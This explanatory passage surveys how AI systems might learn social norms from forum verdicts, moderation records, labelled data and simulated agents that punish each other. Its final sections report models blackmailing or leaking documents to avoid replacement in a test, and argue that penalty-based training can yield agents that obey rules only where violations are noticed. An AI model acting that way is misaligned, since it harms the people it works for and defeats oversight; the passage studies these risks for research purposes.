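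A further problem is that the forum's commenters are often blunt, so a tactful answer can look like flattery beside theirs. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite the top comments more considerately, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but scores on common measures of flattery rose sharply. Participants in their experiment rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the preference was at least as strong among those who thought the poster was in the wrong. *FIGS* (2026) similarly criticises ELEPHANT for counting any acknowledgement of a user's feelings towards sycophancy, even in an otherwise correct and independent reply.

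An AI system trained to match the forum might therefore learn rudeness along with the norms. Making it more polite afterwards risks making it more deferential. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The score was 0.48 when the model wrote its answer first and then revised only the wording.

### Who gives the verdicts

The forum has more than 22 million subscribers, but they are not a representative sample of humanity. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) identified 105,376 users who had stated their age and gender in posts. About 69% were women, and the median year of birth was 1998. The researchers then analysed 126,716 comments for which both the commenter and the original poster had given their age and gender. Women wrote 81% of these comments.

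Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to judge a poster not at fault if they shared the poster's gender. The gap grew to 5.4 points when the other person in the conflict was of a different gender. They were also somewhat more lenient towards posters close to their own age.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the mix of commenters matters. Women who posted received about 82% of their comments from women, while men received only 20% from men. Multiplying this 62-point difference by the 3.18-point bias suggests that the shortage of male commenters would make a man about two percentage points less likely than a woman to get a favourable verdict from any one commenter for the same conduct. That could change the outcome of an evenly divided case but would hardly affect a clear one. The estimate covers only users who disclosed their gender, and the data cannot prove that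 shared gender caused the leniency.

It would be a greater problem if most commenters knew little about the kind of life they were judging. A young American may have firm opinions about how much a married son owes his parents, and people in another country may disagree with nearly all of those opinions. The commenters also hear only one side. If a poster leaves out what he said before his sister walked out, he may get a verdict that fits his story but is wrong about what happened.

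The number of verdicts can also exaggerate how much independent evidence there is, because later commenters can read earlier verdicts. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 participants to judge dilemmas from the forum, then showed some of them what percentage of its users agreed with them, without showing any arguments. Among the participants who saw the percentages, 15.9% of judgements weakened, meaning that people changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% among those who did not. Many others became more confident.

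To account for the influence of earlier verdicts on later ones, an AI system could give more weight to the first few verdicts, or researchers could ask new people to judge the story without seeing the thread.

Even an independent, representative crowd could be wrong. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, a set of notes on an online forum, warns that popularity is a poor test of what is right, and that models trained on everyone's feedback could pressure people with unusual views to conform. Reddit's verdicts are better suited to predicting how many of its English-speaking users would blame someone than to deciding whether that person deserves blame.

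### When outrage earns approval

Posters on "Am I the Asshole" ask for a verdict, but on most social media people condemn others unprompted and in front of an audience. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Experiments with 240 people supported the idea that people learned to do this from the approval itself. Users also adjusted to how much outrage was normal in their networks. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, feedback on individual posts had less effect.

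Likes on an angry post reward the person who wrote it for punishing someone, which gives people a motive to punish that has little to do with how bad the offence was. Bystanders in the laboratory similarly punished partly to look trustworthy. An AI system that judged offences by the amount of outrage about them would partly be measuring what each audience enjoyed. To estimate this effect, it could compare how the same person reacts to similar offences before and after one of their posts becomes popular, but it would need the history of likes as well as the posts.

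Most people never contribute to this record. *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024) cites research in which 10% of Twitter users produced 97% of the political posts. On those figures, a system that counted posts would give the average user in that 10% about 290 times as much weight as the average user in the other 90%. Counting each user once would reduce this imbalance but would still leave out everyone who reads without posting.

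Robertson and colleagues argue that the most active users also tend to be the most extreme, which gives other people a false picture of what is normal. They discuss an objection from researchers who found that people are about as hostile offline as online, so that the internet only makes hostile people more visible. The objection matters for whether the internet changes people's character, but less for an AI system learning from the posts, because the hostile minority would still be overrepresented in them.

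### Labels for offensive speech

Platforms cannot read everything their users write, so they train software to detect abuse, usually on examples that people have labelled. Maarten Sap and colleagues examined several widely used sets of labels in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Labellers had marked tweets as toxic more often when the tweets contained features of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Models trained on these labels learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to classify a tweet as offensive if it was in that dialect or its author identified as African American.

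The labellers saw every tweet they judged, so the problem was not unequal detection, as it is when police patrol one neighbourhood more than another. Many labellers had probably misread the words, since an expression that is friendly between two speakers of the dialect can sound like an insult to an outsider. Labellers became less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. An AI system that learns from such labels therefore needs information about which community's norms the labeller had in mind and whether the labeller understood them.

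The wording of the question also matters. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compared two ways of collecting labels. Some people looked at photographs of dogs and said whether each one looked aggressive, without knowing about any rule. Others read a rule banning aggressive dogs from a block of flats and said whether each dog broke it. The researchers did the same with clothes and a dress code, meals and a school's food policy, and online comments and a forum's guidelines.

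People who answered the factual question reported features that would break the rule more often than people who had seen the rule reported violations, which suggests that people don't apply rules mechanically. People who know they are judging a violation may allow for the circumstances or want a clearer case before they condemn someone. Models trained on the factual labels therefore judged more harshly, finding more violations than people who had seen the rule.

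If labellers say whether comments contain insults, and a platform uses their answers to train software that removes comments, the software may remove friendly teasing that the same labellers would have allowed. Their answers would be accurate, but nobody asked them whether the comments should be removed. Moderators' decisions avoid this particular problem, because a moderator who removes a comment has judged that it broke a rule.

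### Suspensions and the rules behind them

Moderators may still punish some groups more than others, and critics often take this as proof of bias. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues tested that inference in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American presidential election. Users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one.

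The Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did, so the finding doesn't depend on the judgment of left-leaning fact-checkers. A politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters. For example, if a platform suspended everyone who shared more than five hoaxes a month, and 8% of one party's supporters did so but only 2% of the other's, the first party's supporters would be suspended at four times the rate even though the platform never considered party.

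The study shows that the ratio of 4.4 is not enough to prove bias, but it does not show that Twitter was neutral. The researchers could not see why the company suspended each account, and it might have treated some users unfairly as well. An AI system that adjusted the record until both parties had equal suspension rates could end up treating the same hoax as a worse offence when one side shared it. An independent measure of conduct revealed a bias in Florida's speeding tickets, but here it revealed a difference in behaviour that could explain at least part of the gap.

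Much more public data on moderation has become available since then. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms that remove or restrict a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground for it, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Amaury Trujillo and colleagues audited the first 100 days, during which the eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million entries.

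The audit found that platforms had only partly followed the database's design and differed greatly in what they reported. Many entries were inconsistent, and some conflicted with the platforms' own transparency reports. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. An AI system therefore cannot determine whether a platform that reports ten times as many hate speech removals as another has more hateful users, stricter rules or staff who fill in the form differently.

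Even perfectly consistent entries would be of limited use for learning norms. They do not include the post, so a system could learn that a platform removed something as harassment but not what the person had said. They also leave out posts that moderators reviewed and left up. Platforms justify most restrictions by their own terms of service, not by law, and software makes many of the decisions. Entries for those automated decisions show what a company programmed its software to remove, but not whether users minded the post.

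A single forum's moderation log, though much smaller, can be more informative if it keeps both the removed posts and the complaints that moderators rejected. A system could then compare a joke that a moderator removed with a similar one that the same moderator allowed, and look for the difference.

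## Artificial agents trained on sanctions

A forum's log shows what its moderators did, but outsiders can seldom tell why they did it or how often they chose not to act. In a simulated world, researchers can record every chance to punish, and they set the agents' goals. Simulations can therefore show what an AI system would learn from a nearly complete record of sanctions.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built groups of agents that learn from a public record of sanctions. They wanted a signal that machines from different companies could share with each other and with people. Everyone on the road can hear a honk, for example, whereas the makers of self-driving cars may not want to publish their reward functions and human drivers have none to publish.

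The agents in these simulations can fire a beam at others nearby. One hit freezes the target for 25 time steps. A second hit within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

### A list of every opportunity

Whenever agent i has agent j within range, Vinitsky and colleagues' simulation adds an entry (i, j, c, z) to a list that all the agents can read. Here c is the scene as i saw it, and z is 1 if i zapped j and 0 if not. Police files, ethnographies and most moderation logs leave out the cases where someone could have punished another person but didn't. Vinitsky and colleagues count every zero as approval, so in their comparison with traffic, a driver counts as approving of everyone within earshot whenever they aren't honking.

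Each agent uses the list to train a classifier, a neural network that takes a scene c and outputs Ψ(c), the probability that the group would punish in it. Training minimises the average over the entries of

−z · log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c))

If the classifier outputs 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when a zap follows and 2.3 when none does.

Because zaps are rare, the researchers drew batches of 32 zaps and 1,024 missed opportunities and gave the two sets equal total weight. As a result, a well-trained classifier outputs more than 0.5 whenever agents zap in a scene more often than they do on average. If agents zap at 3% of all opportunities but at 5% of those where the target is grey, the classifier's output for grey targets would be about 0.63. It would therefore class grey targets as disapproved of, although agents don't zap them 19 times in 20. This is a sensible way to interpret the absence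 of punishment in a community that seldom punishes, but it also means that the classifier will label some scenes as disapproved of in almost any record, even if the zaps were nearly random.

The agents have a built-in reward for punishing as the group does. An agent gets a bonus of α if it zaps when its classifier's output is at least 0.5, loses β if it zaps when the output is lower, and gets nothing if it doesn't zap. In one game α was 0.2 and β was 0.4. Agents get no bonus for obeying, so they have to learn to obey from the zaps they receive.

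### Berries and pollution

In the berry game, 16 agents share a field with 384 sites, each of which can grow red, green or blue berries. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Any agent can replant a site in another colour, but this takes time away from eating. The more sites have the same colour, the faster berries of that colour grow. By the game's formula, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix of three. The agents therefore do best if they agree on a colour, but each scores more if it leaves the planting to others. An agent takes on the colour of the last berry it planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting.

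In the cleaning game, the agents eat apples, which grow faster when there is much more of one kind of pollution than of the other. The agents therefore have to agree on which kind to clean up.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times. In the berry game, groups with the classifier turned more than half of the field one colour on average. In both games, they earned more than groups without it, even after penalties for zaps. They zapped about as often as the other groups in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain came from choosing different targets.

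The results varied widely between runs, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If a group happened to plant a lot of blue early on and zapped agents who weren't planting, the classifiers learned that planting blue was acceptable, and the bonus then reinforced the pattern. If every agent eats an equal share of each colour, an all-blue field is worth two-thirds as much as an all-red or all-green one, but still more than twice as much as an even mix. So the group is better off with the blue norm than with none, and the others will probably zap an agent that starts planting red on its own.

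An AI system could correctly infer from this group's list that its members expect each other to plant blue. If it also inferred that they like blue berries, it would be wrong about every member. The list includes every opportunity and the agents have no private opinions to hide, so missing data, biased detection or insincere punishers would not explain the error.

### Zaps that were not disapproval

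The agents also zapped each other to win food, since a frozen rival cannot reach a berry. The list records these zaps like any others. The classifiers soon became good at predicting zaps from a single image, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the early pattern was simple, such as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. If so, the bonus would have rewarded other agents for copying attacks on rivals for food as if they were enforcing a norm.

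Rivalry also accounted for some of the antisocial punishment in the public goods games, where it was hard to detect. It would be easier to detect here because each entry includes the scene. An AI system could compare how often agents zap a grey agent when a berry is within reach and when none is.

Agents were also sometimes punished by mistake. Once a field was nearly all one colour, there was little left to replant, so agents that had done their share turned grey and looked like free riders. They learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid this. The researchers changed the game so that agents in a nearly uniform field mostly kept their colour.

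### When nobody breaks the rule any more

The researchers had to stop training the classifiers partway through each run. In ten runs of the cleaning game where they let the training continue, the group's earnings rose sharply and then declined.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two explanations but could not establish which is right. One is that the classifier loses its ability to recognize free riding. Once free riding has nearly disappeared, the list contains no new examples of it, and a neural network can forget a pattern it is no longer trained on. Free riding can then return without punishment. This is the problem of the empty record again, except that here the classifier had earlier examples to learn from.

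The other explanation is that agents still occasionally zap at random, and when nearly everyone cooperates, these zaps hit cooperators. The classifier may then learn to recommend punishing cooperation. Weighting zaps and missed opportunities equally makes this more plausible, because zaps then count for half of the training, however few remain.

Freezing the classifier prevents both problems, but it would also keep the agents from noticing that the group had changed its mind.

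In another test, the classifiers learned only from the sanctions their own agents had seen. Groups with these classifiers still did better than groups without a classifier, but worse than groups with the public list. Sharing a record therefore seems to help, at least when the learners need many examples.

### Rules that the researchers wrote

In other experiments, the researchers chose the rule themselves. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, which extended the 2020 study of silly rules. Their agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents struggled to learn from their own experience which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when others punished them for eating them.

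The agents did even better when the researchers added a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry. In the original model of silly rules, members learn from such a rule how many punishers there are. Here the rule helped by giving agents more practice at punishing, since agents learned to comply only after others had learned to enforce. But an AI system that read this group's punishments would find both taboos enforced, and would need other evidence to tell which berry was poisonous.

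These agents had to work out the rule from what they gained or lost by punishing. *Altared Environments*, an anonymous draft, describes a test of whether displaying the rule helps. Sixteen agents played the berry game under a rule that everyone should plant red. An agent gained 10 points for zapping another agent that wasn't red and lost 10 for zapping one that was. In one version, a display in the middle of the field showed a red berry. A second version had the same rule but no display, and a third had no rule.

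Groups with the display earned the most and groups without a rule earned the least. In groups with a rule, whether or not it was displayed, more than 95% of the field ended up one colour, but where the rule was hidden, several agents were still free riding or planting other colours. During training, correct punishment became more common in the groups with the display, while agents in the groups with the hidden rule largely stopped punishing. A record of punishments in the hidden-rule groups would therefore have shown fewer over time even though some agents were still breaking the rule, and an AI system could have mistaken this decline for obedience or tolerance.

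The draft supports the idea of learning from a legal text and from enforcement together. The agents had to learn what the display meant from the results of their zaps. But the test used only one rule, and the researchers rewarded the agents for enforcing it correctly, which most communities cannot do.

### Learning from obedience

The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) can learn a norm without sanctions, by checking whether self-interest explains what others do. If an agent walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, for example, a rule against taking them would explain why.

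An observer starts with a list of possible norms and a probability for each, and updates each one separately by Bayes' rule:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) · P(norm)

P(action | norm) ∝ exp(Q)

Q is the total payoff the acting agent can expect if it takes the action and follows the norm from then on, with a deduction for any violation. The higher an action's Q, the more likely the agent is to take it.

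Suppose that taking the apples is worth 2 points more than walking past if there is no norm against it, and 2 points less if there is one. An agent then walks past 12% of the time without the norm and 88% of the time with it. An observer who initially gives the norm a probability of 5% raises this to 28% after seeing one agent walk past, 74% after two and just over 95% after three, without anyone having to break the rule or get punished.

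Bicchieri's point that people can hardly learn a prohibition by watching others obey it therefore does not hold when the observer knows how tempting the forbidden act is. In these simulations, observers had a fairly accurate model of what the others wanted. In real life, it is often hard to know what others want. A man who walks past the apples may be obeying a rule, or he may not be hungry.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one Bayesian learner among three experienced agents who followed five norms about apples, land and a polluted river. The learner considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within 300 time steps, whereas agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors this learner, because it started with a list of candidate norms and a working model of its world, while the other agents had to learn from images how to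 find food.

The learner also accepted many norms that did not exist. Over 13 runs, it accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The river never got that dirty, because the other agents kept cleaning it. The learner's confidence in a real norm, which required a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, reached only about 40%. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, which the learner treated as evidence against the duty. A few sanctions might have corrected both mistakes, since people tend to excuse someone who tries to pay and fails, and nobody would have punished an agent for moving beside a dirty river.

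The learner needs so little data partly because it assumes that all the other agents know and follow the same norms, which lets it combine evidence from everyone it sees. If the assumption is false, the evidence can cancel out. In the apple example, one agent that takes the apples exactly offsets one that walks past. In a village where half the people follow a religious rule against eating a certain food and the other half don't, such a learner could watch for a year and end with the same beliefs about the rule that it started with. The simulated agents could learn separate duties for cleaners and farmers, but only because the two looked different and the list of possible norms included norms about those roles.

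Assuming that norms already exist can also create them. In another experiment, three agents started with no established norms, and each tried out possible norms to see whether they held. The others mistook these trials for obedience and became more confident that the norms existed, until all three firmly believed in the same ones. Many of these norms served no purpose. No agent had wanted them or punished anyone. The norms spread somewhat like the unpopular norm in the Emperor's Dilemma model, but through a mistake about what the others already believed, without any pressure to conform.

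### Agents that match whatever gets rewarded

*Alignment by Socialization* presents a theory of what agents learn when people keep rewarding some of their choices and not others. For example, an assistant might have to choose between sending a document to complete its task and withholding it to respect a rule of conduct. In the model, many copies of an agent face the same choice at once. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that took it have successors.

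Suppose that people reward completing the task in 80% of cases and following the rule in 20%. If every copy always completes the task, the whole population disappears the first time that people reward the rule. In the long run, a population grows fastest if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule. An agent can learn this split by counting. It completes the task with probability

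(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where n is the number of times the situation has come up, k is the number of times the task was the rewarded choice, and α and β set the agent's initial leaning. If α and β are both 1 and people have rewarded the rule all 100 times, the probability of breaking it is 1 in 102.

With enough experience, this probability approaches the frequency with which the environment rewards the task. The formula does not depend on who gives the rewards or whether they are right to give them. The paper acknowledges that selection favours what gets rewarded, "not necessarily what humans ought to value". If the rewards came from a police force that overlooked speeding more often when the driver was white, the agent would accurately learn a different tradeoff for each group of drivers.

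Later training can also undo what the agent has learned. Suppose that after those 100 cases, the agent moves to a test environment where an automated scorer rewards only finished tasks. It takes another 100 cases before half the copies break the rule. But if someone checks one copy's decision in each case, they are more likely than not to see a violation within the first 12.

An agent that gives recent experience more weight is much easier to change. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, seven cases in the test environment are enough to make most copies break the rule, however long people had trained it before. Small neural networks behaved similarly. Those that kept retraining on their whole history broke the rule about 12% of the time after 21 task-only cases per situation, while those trained only on the newest case broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four.

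This suggests an alternative to freezing the classifier in the cleaning game, which is to keep old entries in the agents' training data. The agents might then have kept the ability to recognize free riding after it had disappeared. But they would have been slow to detect a real change in the norm, as in the café example, unless the entries had dates.

### Does reward teach a norm or a price?

An agent can know a norm perfectly and still break it. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that training that rewards and penalises behaviour can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against the gain from breaking it.

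Their example is an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and must never disclose the contents of its client's private messages. As a norm, this rule covers every kind of disclosure, including kinds nobody has thought of. It also makes the value of the deal irrelevant, so a stalled negotiation is no reason to disclose a message. Another norm might still override it, for instance if a message revealed a threat to someone's life. A reward function has none of this structure. It adds points for closing the deal and subtracts points for a disclosure, and the agent learns to compare the totals.

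Suppose training gives an agent 5 points for closing a deal and takes away 10 for disclosing a message, but reviewers notice only 30% of disclosures. An agent that discloses a message to close a deal gains 5 points and loses 3 on average, so training encourages it to disclose. The trainers could raise the penalty to 20, which would increase the average loss to 6 points, more than the agent gains. But when the agent later handles a deal worth ten times as much, the gain again exceeds the average loss.

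On this argument, training with penalties therefore has two weaknesses: a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty even if the reviewers notice every violation, and the violations they miss go unpenalised. Because of the second weakness, a system that always complies and one that complies only where a violation would be noticed leave the same training records. Baum and colleagues concede that training may still produce a system that always complies, which is simpler, but they argue that its behaviour in training could not prove that it always complies.

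As evidence that gains can outweigh a learned norm, Baum and colleagues cite a test by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which put 16 models in simulated companies where a model could avoid replacement or reach its goal only by blackmail or leaking documents. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used blackmail in 96% of runs, and explicit instructions against it reduced the behaviour without stopping it. Because the test left no harmless option, these figures do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic has since reported that its later models score zero on this test, after training on documents about its principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about penalties does not apply to this kind of training, which does not penalise violations, but they reply that a good test score still shows only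 how a model behaves where violations would be noticed.

The agents described earlier have these weaknesses to different degrees. In the berry game, an agent that breaks the norm is punished only if another agent is close enough to zap it. The agents of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract a penalty whenever they believe they are breaking a norm, whether or not anyone sees it. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal, a robot also counts a predicted judgement of "wrongful" against an act, seen or not. In both designs, a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty.

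*Alignment by Socialization* offers the best reply to that remaining problem, although it was not written as one. Its counting formula includes how often people rewarded an action but not how much the action was worth, so offering more for a violation doesn't change what the agent does. The experiments with neural networks partly support this. Researchers trained networks on tasks with stakes of up to 3, then tested them at 6 in situations where people never rewarded the task. Networks trained to predict which action people would reward broke the rule 8% or 9% of the time. Networks trained to maximise their own reward broke it 69% to 83% of the time, although they had never broken it at the stakes used in training.

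So it may matter whether an AI system learns to predict sanctions or to avoid them. The networks were very small, though, and adding one input to a predicting network raised its violations at the higher stakes to 43%. The reply also does not address the other weakness, because the model assumes that the agent correctly sees which action people approve of. If reviewers missed 70% of disclosures and rewarded the closed deals, a counting agent would learn that disclosure is the right choice 70% of the time.

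In *Norms at a Price*, an earlier version of the argument, Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) accept that a system can learn what a norm says from people's corrections, as long as something other than reward makes the agent follow it. A sanction record could help write the list of forbidden acts in a form that people can read and dispute, and a separate program could then block those acts. In the email example, the program would hold any message to an unapproved recipient until a person had checked it.

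An agent cannot get past a block of this kind by accepting a penalty, but the block is only as good as the list of norms behind it. If the list came from a learner like the one that accepted 13 norms when only five existed, the program would forbid many harmless acts, and the agent could not discover the mistake by trying them. The method also works only for acts that a program can recognise. Baum and colleagues admit that it does not suit norms that need interpretation in each case, such as those against misleading someone. Many of the norms in everyday sanction records need such interpretation, including most of those that people argue about on "Am I the Asshole".
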